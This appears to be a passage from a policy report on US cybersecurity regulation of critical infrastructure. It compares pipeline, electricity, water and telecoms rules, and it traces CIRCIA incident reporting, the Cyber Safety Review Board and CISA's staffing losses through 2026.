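The gas industry welcomed the change. Speaking for the American Gas Association in *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, Denbow (2024) called the first version "a textbook case study of what a regulator should not do" and credited technical meetings between TSA and operators for the improvement. TSA had acted on some of the concerns the industry raised while the 2021 directive was being drafted, but detailed technical meetings at that stage might have prevented more of the problems. Security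 directives don't require public consultation, but an agency can still review a draft privately with the operators' engineers.

Flexible rules require more expertise from the regulator. An inspector can check a list of required settings without much training, but judging whether an unusual design achieves the same protection takes an engineer. TSA's pipeline staff had grown from six to 39 by the time of the second directive, according to the agency, but TSA still needed an emergency team of cyber experts, policy writers and lawyers to handle the requests for alternatives.

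### Compliance with the pipeline rules

In September 2023 the department's inspector general, DHS OIG (2023), concluded that the 2021 directives should strengthen defences if operators followed them, but that TSA had not ensured that all operators did so on time. Several critical operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the second directive. TSA had sent warning notices and agreed action plans, but it had no formal tracking system and could not easily identify which requirements remained unmet, according to HSToday. GAO had found the same weakness five years earlier in the voluntary programme, and it persisted after the rules became compulsory.

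In January 2024, GAO also found that TSA's directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them (ITPro, *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*). No published study shows whether attacks on covered pipelines did less damage after 2021. A study could compare covered pipelines with all others, which stayed under voluntary guidelines (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities*, 2022). However, TSA chose the most important pipelines for the directives, and attackers may prefer those too, which would bias the comparison.

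The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them, so the agency has reissued them annually. Denbow complained that each version changed some requirements, and that companies repeatedly had to rebuild their compliance procedures with little formal say. In November 2024 TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways, with the normal public comment period. The American Gas Association (2025) called some of the proposed requirements "operationally unattainable", and other associations, including GPA Midstream (2025), wanted TSA to cover only the systems that operators themselves designated as critical. That request deserves suspicion, because a third of the most important pipeline systems had once reported no critical facilities. The permanent rule was still a proposal in June 2026, five years after the emergency that led TSA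 to issue temporary directives.

### Electricity's compulsory standards

Electric utilities already had compulsory cybersecurity standards when Colonial shut down. In August 2003, a blackout unrelated to hacking cut power across much of the Northeast and Midwest. At the time, an industry council wrote the rules for keeping the grid stable, and following them was voluntary. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made such rules compulsory for the high-voltage grid and expressly included cybersecurity.

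The council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC drafts each standard with utility engineers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. FERC approved the first compulsory cybersecurity standards in 2008. The standards are strictest for the control centres and substations whose loss would do the most damage to the grid.

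NERC can fine a utility up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fight brewing over pipeline security*. An oil industry official told the newspaper that such standards would not suit pipelines, because threats and technology change faster than prescriptive rules. The worry is fair, since the process took more than four years to go from a blackout to approved cybersecurity standards. But people who run the equipment help write NERC's standards, so they avoid the defect that most annoyed pipeline operators in 2021. The drawback is that utilities have considerable influence over their own rules, and FERC has to notice when a draft is too lenient.

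The electricity rules also covered only the electricity sector. Natural gas fuelled about 40 per cent of the country's power generation in 2021, and much of it was delivered as needed through pipelines that had only voluntary guidelines, according to E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight*. A utility could follow every NERC standard and still lose generation because a hacker had cut off its gas. This is the problem of two connected firms again, except that only the utility was required to protect itself.

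### The 2023 strategy and the 2024 memorandum

Since 1998, federal policy had treated regulation as a last resort. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 abandoned that position. It credited voluntary approaches with meaningful improvements but concluded that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes." The administration planned to set minimum requirements under existing laws, ask Congress for new powers where those laws fell short, and hold software companies more responsible for insecure products. It also promised performance-based rules that built on existing standards.

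The evidence for "inconsistent" was strong. Under the same guidelines, some pipeline operators had welcomed TSA's reviewers while others had reported having no critical facilities. "Inadequate" was harder to establish, because nobody had reliable figures on the damage, and TSA's voluntary programme had been so short of staff that underfunding might partly explain its failure. Still, the 1998 policy had allowed regulation if the market failed, and a company whose security lapse left drivers along the East Coast short of fuel for a week was a good example of such a failure.

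In April 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. It replaced a 2013 directive, kept the 16 sectors and their lead agencies, and confirmed CISA as national coordinator. Biden directed agencies to use their existing powers to establish minimum security requirements, and CISA to list the companies whose failure would do the widest damage. The Solarium Commission had wanted Congress to impose security duties on such companies, but the memorandum could only provide for identifying them, because a president can't give an agency regulatory power that Congress has withheld.

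### Water: a memorandum withdrawn after seven months

Federal law already required states to conduct regular inspections of drinking water systems, called sanitary surveys, which cover things like pumps, pipes and treatment. In March, the day after the 2023 strategy appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in a memorandum that these surveys must also cover the cybersecurity of equipment used to produce and deliver water. The agency described this as an interpretation of existing rules, so it didn't go through the long public process for issuing a new regulation.

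Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had in fact created a new duty without the required consultation. States would have to find inspectors who understood computers as well as water systems, and small utilities would have to pay for improvements. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, so the court never decided whether it was legal.

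The shortcut saved time at first but left the sector without the inspections. The July 2026 attacks on water services hit the kind of equipment the EPA had wanted inspectors to examine. An inspection might have found exposed equipment and weak passwords, but a sanitary inspector with brief training might not have recognised them, and a small utility might not have fixed them.

### Telecoms: a ruling reversed within a year

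The Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone and internet companies became public in the autumn of 2024. The hackers could obtain call records, and in some cases reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated telephone companies but had no general cybersecurity standard for their networks.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The law requires carriers to ensure that any interception on their premises is properly authorised, and the commission read this as a duty to protect the whole network. It also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk.

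The FCC reversed the ruling in November 2025, after its majority changed. The new leadership argued that the previous leadership had misread the law, that the ruling was vague and ineffective, and that carriers had already agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily. Supporters of the ruling could answer that carriers had been free to do this before Salt Typhoon and had not done enough. Neither side can show that its approach works, because the ruling did not last long enough to change much and outsiders can't easily check voluntary promises.

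### Four sectors compared

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI developers from seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Regimes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security. The four sectors here fit that conclusion fairly well.

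| Sector | Legal authority | Expertise | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A 2005 law that expressly covers cybersecurity | Industry engineers draft the standards and FERC reviews them | Audits and large fines | Standards in force since 2008, with no good measure of harm prevented |
| Pipelines | A 2001 law with emergency powers | Very little at TSA before 2018, more since, with help from CISA | Inspections and warning notices, with fines available | Temporary rules since 2021, late compliance by some operators, no permanent rule by June 2026 |
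| Water | General drinking water law, which the EPA reinterpreted | State inspectors, most of them trained in sanitation | None took effect | Memorandum withdrawn in 2023 |
| Telecoms | A 1994 wiretapping law, which the FCC reinterpreted | Mostly inside the carriers | The proposed annual certification never took effect | Ruling reversed in 2025 |

### Why the results were so uneven

Weak legal authority best explains why the EPA's cybersecurity policy for water systems was stopped. Congress had not clearly told the agency to regulate the cybersecurity of these systems through state inspections, so three states could block the policy by suing. TSA's pipeline directives imposed heavier burdens on richer companies, also without a public comment period, but operators mostly responded by negotiating. They had less reason to sue because TSA could cite a statute allowing it to act without notice.

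The same explanation works less well for telecoms. The FCC's legal argument was open to challenge, but new commissioners who preferred voluntary cooperation reversed the ruling. They might also have repealed a rule with a firmer legal basis, though that would have been harder. TSA's directives survived the same change of administration and were still in force in January 2026.

Between 2001 and 2021, TSA had the authority to regulate pipelines but lacked the staff and the will to use it. After 2021 it did issue rules, but they suited office computers better than pipeline equipment, and the agency struggled to track who had complied. More authority would not have solved these problems. Congress would have had to pay for engineers and inspectors before the emergency, when few voters were interested in pipeline security.

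Sector rules also miss many suppliers. In 2012 hackers broke into Telvent, which supplied remote monitoring tools to large energy companies. In April 2018 attacks on outside data services disrupted communications between several gas pipeline companies and their customers. TSA's directives bind pipeline owners, so suppliers have only the duties owners can write into contracts. A large oil company may be able to insist on good terms, but a town's water department can't dictate much to a cloud provider that also serves banks, hospitals and the Pentagon.

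Cloud and software companies formally belong to the information technology sector, whose lead agency is CISA, but CISA has no power to set security standards for them. Even NERC's supply-chain standard places its duties on the utility, not the vendor. Regulating a shared supplier directly would sometimes be cheaper than making thousands of customers check it separately, but a mistake in the regulator's rules could then affect every sector at once.

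### The cost of overlapping rules

Companies in the regulated sectors complain instead that too many agencies regulate the same networks. Suppose a fuel company owns a pipeline and the marine terminal at the end of it, and one office network serves both. TSA regulates the pipeline and the Coast Guard regulates the terminal, so the company may have to write two security plans and go through two inspections for the same network. If the agencies define a critical system differently, it may also need two lists of critical systems. CISA adds a third set of duties under CIRCIA, to report cyber incidents.

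This example is realistic. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service described three rules that the Coast Guard, TSA and CISA were pursuing at the same time, each with its own definitions, timelines and reporting requirements. All three agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security. If agencies within a single department can't agree on common terms, agreement will be much harder among the 37 agencies whose regulations GAO counted.

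The industry's evidence on the burden of the rules is suggestive but incomplete. The 380 requests for alternative measures show that the 2021 directive created a great deal of work for both sides. Denbow testified that "constant pivoting" to meet new versions took staff away from security, and called some of the added technical requirements extremely costly. But associations that want fewer rules have an interest in stressing the expense, and their complaints included no figure for the money or staff time spent on duplication alone.

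Rules that contradict each other need a different remedy from rules that repeat each other. The pipeline associations claimed in 2021 that TSA's directive could conflict with other agencies' safety regulations. A company can't resolve such a conflict itself, so the agencies have to change a rule. Repetition wastes money but leaves the company able to comply, and reciprocity is an easier remedy. Under reciprocity, one regulator accepts another's inspection or approved plan as proof of compliance with its own rule. GPA Midstream and other associations asked TSA in 2025 to take the lead in arranging this.

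In 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director began asking companies for examples of conflicting rules. The following year Senator Peters and the Republican James Lankford introduced a bill to create a committee of regulators, under the director, to develop common minimum requirements, but that Congress ended without passing it. The administration could encourage agencies to cooperate, but each one works under its own statute. A regulator that accepts another agency's inspection will also still get the blame if a company in its sector fails.

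Harmonisation could also weaken security if agencies settled on the easiest set of requirements to meet. A common minimum with stricter additions for dangerous equipment would avoid this, though companies would then argue about the additions. Harmonisation would do little for small water utilities, many of which face few cybersecurity requirements. Sector-by-sector rules had left some networks with several supervisors and others with almost none, so it was reasonable both for industry to testify about excessive regulation and for the EPA to try to introduce basic inspections.

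### How far the electricity model extends

The electricity industry shows that an industry can operate under binding cybersecurity standards for many years and contribute its expertise to them. A former utility director quoted in Stars and Stripes said that pipeline companies were still resisting similar rules while utilities were upgrading their systems to meet the new standards. The fines and audits probably account for much of this difference. NERC's process also depends on both partnership with companies and authority over them, which weakens the claim that an agency must choose between the two.

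Many utilities, though, charge prices set by regulators, who normally let them recover reasonable security costs from customers who can't easily switch to another supplier. A manufacturer that raised its prices to pay for better security might lose sales to a competitor that didn't. Frontier AI developers also compete on price, and they have no regulator to approve a surcharge for compliance.

Regulated prices can't be the whole explanation, because pipelines have them too. FERC sets the rates of interstate pipelines (Morgan Lewis, 2019), while state commissions oversee the prices of local gas utilities. Denbow complained that these commissions were reluctant to approve spending on physical security when TSA rated the threat as low. A clear federal requirement could therefore help a gas utility pay for protection by giving it a justification to show the commission. Before 2021, pipelines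 had similar means of paying but no such requirement, which suggests that price regulation makes a standard affordable but doesn't lead to one.

Close oversight also depends on the number of operators. NERC and its regional bodies can repeatedly audit the owners of large power plants and high-voltage lines, and TSA could concentrate on about 100 critical facilities. There are too many water systems to give each one the same attention, but frontier AI has few enough leading developers to make this possible.

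We still don't know how much damage NERC's standards have prevented. They don't cover most of the local lines that bring power to homes, and utilities had strong reasons to avoid blackouts before any standard existed. A long period without a major attack wouldn't prove that the standards work. Pipelines went almost twenty years under voluntary guidelines before Colonial shut down, and for most of that time TSA could have cited the same record as proof that those guidelines were working.

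## 2021–2026: Reporting incidents and investigating them

When Colonial Pipeline shut down in 2021, no general law required a private company to tell the federal government that hackers had broken into its network. Congress created that duty across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors when it passed CIRCIA in 2022. In November 2026 companies still did not have to report under the law, because the final rule was awaiting White House approval. President Biden also created a board to investigate major incidents. It published three reviews before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

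### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the company's network by January 2019, according to GAO. That October they added harmless code to Orion to test whether their changes would reach customers. In 2020 they added a back door. They inserted it while SolarWinds was turning its source code into the finished product, so the source code itself looked clean.

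Customers then installed the back door as part of a routine update. Nearly 18,000 received it, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The hackers spied on only about 100 companies and government agencies.

In November 2020, FireEye, a company that investigates security breaches, noticed something odd in its own network. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that almost 100 investigators followed every lead and still could not tell how the hackers had got in. The earliest trace was on a server running SolarWinds software, so they took the software apart and found the back door. FireEye then announced the breach "without a requirement to report", as the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, put it. Warner wondered whether the government would otherwise still have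 been unaware of the breach.

A duty to report could have helped officials work out who else the hackers had reached once the operation was discovered, but it would not have exposed the operation sooner, because victims can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. Senator Marco Rubio asked who had a complete view of what the hackers had done, and nobody did. GAO found that sharing information was slow and difficult even among federal agencies, and that some agencies had kept too little data for investigators to use. The committee had also invited Amazon, whose infrastructure the hackers had used for part of the operation, but Amazon declined to attend.

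FireEye was also an unusual victim because it had the skill to find the back door and its customers expected it to know about breaches. A manufacturer might have missed the back door, or found it and followed its lawyers' advice to keep quiet.

Some technology executives accepted that voluntary disclosure was not enough. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the country should "sometimes even require" companies to share information about attacks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021). Mandia suggested putting the duty to report on "first responders", the firms that victims hire to investigate. In written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021), he proposed that these firms report to the government confidentially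 and without fear of being sued.

Mandia's idea could have let the government learn about a large share of serious attacks from a small number of firms, since FireEye alone was handling more than 150 breaches at the time of the hearing. But some victims might have avoided hiring a firm that had to inform the government. Congress instead required the victims to report, and lets them have a security firm, insurer or lawyer file for them.

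### What CIRCIA requires

Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. Its text in U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) gives an organisation 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, counting from when it reasonably believes one has occurred. The organisation has 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack did not count as substantial.

Suppose a large hospital can't open its patient records on Monday morning, and by noon its staff believe ransomware is the cause. The hospital has until noon on Thursday to report the attack. If it pays the attackers at six on Tuesday evening, it must report the payment by six on Wednesday evening, and it can report the attack and the payment together. The report describes the affected systems, the weakness the attackers used, the defences in place, and the amount and destination of the ransom. If the hospital learns a week later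 that the attackers also copied the records, it must send an update. It must also preserve the evidence, and CISA has proposed requiring this for two years.

Congress tried to remove the main reasons for not reporting. Regulators can't take action against the hospital using information they obtained solely from its report. Nobody can sue the hospital for submitting the report, use the report as evidence in court or obtain it through a freedom of information request. CISA must also hide the hospital's identity when it warns other companies. But patients can still sue over the breach itself, and regulators can still act on what they learn elsewhere.

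If the hospital doesn't report the attack and CISA reads about it in a newspaper, CISA first asks the hospital for information. If CISA doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena but can't delegate that decision. If the hospital ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish the hospital for contempt. The hospital also loses some protection, because CISA may pass what it learns through a subpoena to prosecutors and regulators.

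This gives companies a reason to report early, and it addresses the concern that they won't confide in an agency with power over them. CISA gains the power to demand facts, but a company that reports on time gives regulators no new evidence to use against it. We can't yet tell whether this will reassure companies' lawyers enough.

Enforcement has two gaps. CISA can pursue an unreported attack only if it learns of the attack some other way, so a company that hides a breach well may never receive a request. Congress also exempted state, local and tribal governments from the requests and subpoenas. Many water utilities belong to local governments, so CISA would have no means of enforcing any reporting duty that applies to them.

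The law also requires CISA to check each report for signs of a continuing attack, warn others who may be at risk, and share the report with other federal agencies within 24 hours. CISA must also publish anonymous findings every quarter. The findings would give officials a much better count of attacks, though the first totals will probably rise just because reporting has improved.

### The 2024 proposal

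Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the law covers. CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks after the legal deadline. The rule would cover every organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones in particular fields, such as certain hospitals and communications providers. The largest of these additional groups is made up of 72,000 defence contractors, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

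CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations. They would submit 210,525 reports from 2023 to 2033, or about two for every three organisations. The rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over the same period, an average of about $4,400 per organisation. The government would spend another $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per report, on staff and technology to receive, analyse and share the information.

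The average cost to industry is modest, although an organisation that suffers an attack would pay far more than one that doesn't. Reading and understanding the rule would cost industry the most, followed by keeping records and then reporting. CISA could therefore save industry a good deal, and lose few reports, by exempting organisations that are unlikely ever to have anything to report.

The benefits are harder to estimate. CISA expected the reports to reveal attacks earlier and help software makers fix their products, but this depends on what its analysts do with them. Jaikaran of the Congressional Research Service suggested in *CIRCIA* (April 2024) that Congress might examine CISA's ability to turn the reports into useful intelligence. The automated exchange under the 2015 information-sharing law gives some reason for doubt, since many recipients ignored its warnings for lack of context.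 CIRCIA reports would contain more context, but CISA would need people to read them.

### Why the rule took so long

Companies and trade associations sent CISA hundreds of comments on the proposal, and many objected to how many organisations it would cover. Members of Congress responsible for the law also called the proposal too broad, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused on Scope and Burden*. Congress could have avoided some of this dispute by defining the covered organisations itself. California wrote its definitions for AI incident reporting into the statute, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it, though the statute covers far fewer companies.

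Businesses also wanted CISA to narrow the definition of an incident. CISA's proposed rule would require a power company to report a serious attack on its office computers even if the power stayed on. Speakers at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 warned that this would bring the agency more trivial reports than it could handle (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The Colonial case is a good argument against the narrower definition, because an attack on the company's office network was enough to stop the fuel.

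A narrow definition can produce very few reports, as it has in the electricity industry. In the first four years of NERC's current reporting standard, utilities submitted 16 reports, and none described an attack serious enough to meet the standard's main definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Utilities may have had good defences and few serious incidents, but an agency looking for the early signs of a campaign like SolarWinds would learn little from four reports a year.

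Overlap with other rules caused a second dispute. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements already existed in 2024. At a GAO panel in July 2026, financial industry representatives described having to report one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to investors within four business days. Each requirement defined an incident differently. GAO chose only six panel members, from organisations that had already commented on CIRCIA or on conflicting rules, so it was likely to hear complaints, but the differences in deadlines and definitions are real.

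CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But the 2024 proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. At the June meetings, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to a looser test for the exemption. Electric utilities can already use an Energy Department form to submit their reports under NERC's standard, so two reporting systems can share a form.

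Some companies also feared that CISA would create a target by collecting descriptions of their networks and unfixed weaknesses in one place. They had good reason to worry, since hackers had broken into CISA's system for chemical facilities' security plans in January 2024. In June 2026, CISA invited suggestions on how it could ask companies for less information.

The law required a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, by 4 October 2025. Officials have since blamed lapses in government funding for part of the delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reported that one lapse forced CISA to cancel public meetings planned for March and April 2026. The agency held them in mid-June, two to three months late. But the government had already postponed the rule to May 2026 in a regulatory plan published in August 2025, according to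 Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). The shutdowns of that autumn and the following year therefore can't explain why CISA missed the original deadline. The disputes over scope and overlap probably explain more of it.

CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, almost a year late. The text was not yet public, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Outsiders can't check the result until the rule is published.

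The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. CISA had just introduced a more detailed reporting form, but only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The delay also postpones CIRCIA's requirement that any federal agency that receives an incident report pass it to CISA within 24 hours, which applies only once the final rule takes effect.

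### The Cyber Safety Review Board

At the SolarWinds hearing, Warner had also asked whether the country needed a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, to examine major breaches. In an executive order of 12 May 2021, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to create one, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department set it up in February 2022. Its 15 members included senior officials from agencies such as the FBI, the NSA and CISA, and security experts from companies and research groups. The board could ask companies for evidence but could not compel them to provide it.

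The order required the board to begin with the intrusions that included SolarWinds. The department instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials argued that others had already studied that intrusion closely. Log4j was also more urgent, because attackers were still exploiting it. But the government gave up the chance to get an independent account of why its own defences had failed to detect Russian spies for months.

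Log4j is free software that many other programs use to record their activity. A flaw that became public in December 2021 let attackers take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. In July 2022 the board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organisations don't know which of their products contain Log4j. It found less exploitation than experts had feared, but had difficulty establishing this because companies mostly did not have to report attacks.

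The second review, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. They had broken into some of the world's best-known technology companies by deceiving or bribing employees and by taking over people's phone numbers to intercept login codes. The board urged companies to stop sending those codes by text message, a practice that would still have counted as multi-factor authentication.

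### The Microsoft investigation

In 2023 hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. With the key, they could forge a token for a customer's mailbox without knowing the password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but an error in its systems let the forged tokens work on government accounts too.

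The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023 and told Microsoft. The department's staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed activity records that Microsoft sold only with its more expensive service at the time. As with SolarWinds, a skilled customer discovered the supplier's problem, and a customer with the cheaper service could have missed it.

The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company had stopped replacing this kind of key by hand after the process caused an outage in 2021, and it had no system to warn staff about old keys still in use. Microsoft had also published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key, realised it had no evidence for the theory, and left it uncorrected for months. The board attributed these errors to a corporate culture that gave security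 too little priority. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers got the key.

Microsoft said it accepted responsibility for every problem the board identified. It moved signing keys into specialised hardware that makes them harder to steal. In May 2024, a month after the report criticised the company's leadership, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. The board can't take credit for all of Microsoft's changes. Microsoft had agreed to give more customers the detailed records in July 2023, and had announced a wider security programme that November. A separate Russian intrusion, which it disclosed in January 2024, gave it another reason to act.

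### Conflicts of interest and the end of the board

The board's industry members understood the technology, but some worked for competitors of the companies they might investigate. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft for government email contracts. She did not take part in the Microsoft review. Recusal addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but the review loses that member's expertise. The remaining members may still go easy on a company that could one day employ them, or whose staff could one day investigate their own employer.

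The government members had a similar problem. A Homeland Security official chaired the board, the department chose its subjects, and several members came from agencies whose own performance the board might need to investigate. All the members also had other jobs. Critics wanted a permanent body with full-time investigators and subpoena power. In 2023 the department itself asked Congress to establish the board in law, with limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

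The board could not issue subpoenas, but it still published a harsh report on Microsoft, which cooperated. But Microsoft sells to the federal government and had strong reasons to cooperate. A company with fewer government customers, or with more to fear from lawsuits, might have declined.

The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies when the administration dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The acting secretary cited a need to avoid wasting resources and to focus on national security. The dismissals stopped the review before the board could report. Because the board existed under an executive order, the administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

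### Could a transport-style investigator work?

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order | An act of Congress |
| Members | Officials and industry experts with other jobs | Five full-time members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Choice of cases | The department chose them | The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents and some others |
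| Evidence | Companies could refuse to provide it | It can issue subpoenas and examine wreckage |
| Recommendations | Nobody had to respond | The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days |

Neither body could order a company to change anything. The NTSB has influence because its investigations are thorough, its recommendations are public, and a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, can turn them into rules. No agency has comparable authority over software, so even a cyber board with every power in the right-hand column would depend on companies to follow much of its advice voluntarily.

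Some specialists doubt that the model fits at all. Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, argued in 2021 that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible", according to the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*. A major crash investigation often takes a year or more, and by then hackers may have changed their methods. Hackers also try to destroy the evidence, and some of what the government knows about them is secret. Bolton wanted the government to settle who does what during an attack before it created new bodies.

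These are good reasons not to rely on a review board for warnings, which have to come within days. They matter less when the cause of an attack lies in how a company runs its systems. The board finished its Log4j report about five months after the board was set up, and its Microsoft report took about eight months. The advice to replace old keys would have been just as useful a year later. A board could also investigate only a few attacks each year that affect many organisations, as long as the agencies being investigated don't choose them.

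A law establishing a board would not fully protect it from politics. President Trump removed a member of the NTSB in May 2025, but the agency kept its staff and its legal duty to investigate, so its work continued.

CIRCIA gives part of the review board's job to CISA, which must examine any covered attack likely to do demonstrable harm to the country and publish ways to prevent similar ones. CISA would have the incident reports and subpoena power that the board lacked. However, it would sometimes have to judge its own warnings and response, and it would be investigating companies whose voluntary help it needs for its other work.

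## 2025–2026: CISA loses staff, leadership and partners

CISA is due to take on incident reports and investigations with far fewer people than it had when it proposed the rule. Its staff fell by about a third, from 3,395 in September 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since early 2025, and in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the council through which industries gave the government confidential advice.

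### How CISA lost a third of its staff

Most of CISA's staff losses came within six months. The agency had 3,178 employees in September 2025, then lost 893 of them through layoffs and departures. The Department of Homeland Security barely shrank over the same period because Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew from 22,799 employees to 30,102.

Most of these people left before Congress voted for a smaller CISA. Congress had funded 3,732 positions for fiscal 2025, and it passed the lower 2026 budget on 30 April 2026, a month after the staff count of 2,285. That budget was much closer to the previous one than the White House had wanted.

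| Fiscal year | CISA's budget | Difference from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $2.87 billion | |
| 2026, requested | $2.38 billion | $495 million less |
| 2026, enacted | $2.61 billion | $268 million less |
| 2027, requested | $2.49 billion | $386 million less |

Some Republicans on the relevant committees thought the cut requested for 2026 was too large, according to The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*. Congress therefore cut the budget by only about 9 per cent, but the administration had already let the staff fall by 33 per cent. News reports put the proposed 2027 cut at between $361 million and $707 million, and CyberScoop suggested that the official documents measured it against different baselines.

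A dispute over immigration delayed money that could have stopped CISA's decline. In January 2026 negotiators agreed to let the agency refill some "critical" posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But CISA's money was part of the Department of Homeland Security's budget, which some Democrats would not support without limits on immigration enforcement. The department's funding lapsed on 14 February. The bill passed in April, only after Congress removed annual funding for the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

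### The administration's reasons

President Trump's quarrel with CISA began in 2020, when he fired its first director, Chris Krebs, for publicly affirming that the presidential election had been secure. In April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that treated Krebs as a threat to national security and had "government censorship" in its title. The administration complained that CISA's work on election misinformation had turned into policing what Americans could say. The White House has since proposed ending the agency's election security work.

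Critics answer that CISA was really punished for contradicting the president. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, adds that Republicans confused CISA's work with other Homeland Security programmes, including a separate disinformation board that the department closed in 2022. Concern about censorship also doesn't explain the breadth of the cuts, since the administration could have ended the misinformation work and left the rest alone. Its 2027 budget would also end work on chemical plant safety, reduce the number of security advisers around the country and cut training for infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

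The administration also argues that CISA can do its job with less. In late August 2026 the agency stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, calling them redundant. Some may have been redundant, but similar assessments seem to have helped the water utilities that requested them from the Environmental Protection Agency.

CISA issued a demanding new directive to federal departments in June and finished the incident-reporting rule in the autumn, so James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape cyber policy before Trump, went too far when he told McKay that the agency no longer functioned. Lewis was more persuasive about small water utilities, some of which have a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in their spare time. If a utility like that loses a free assessment, it probably can't buy another, as a big bank could.

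### Nominees stuck in the Senate

By November 2026, CISA had gone almost two years without a confirmed director. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew that year after months of waiting, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). Senators had placed holds on his nomination over unrelated disputes. A hold is a senator's warning that they will object to a quick vote, and Senate leaders often leave a nominee waiting rather than spend days overcoming the objection. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. Several other senior officials left in 2026, including the chief information officer and the head of personnel.

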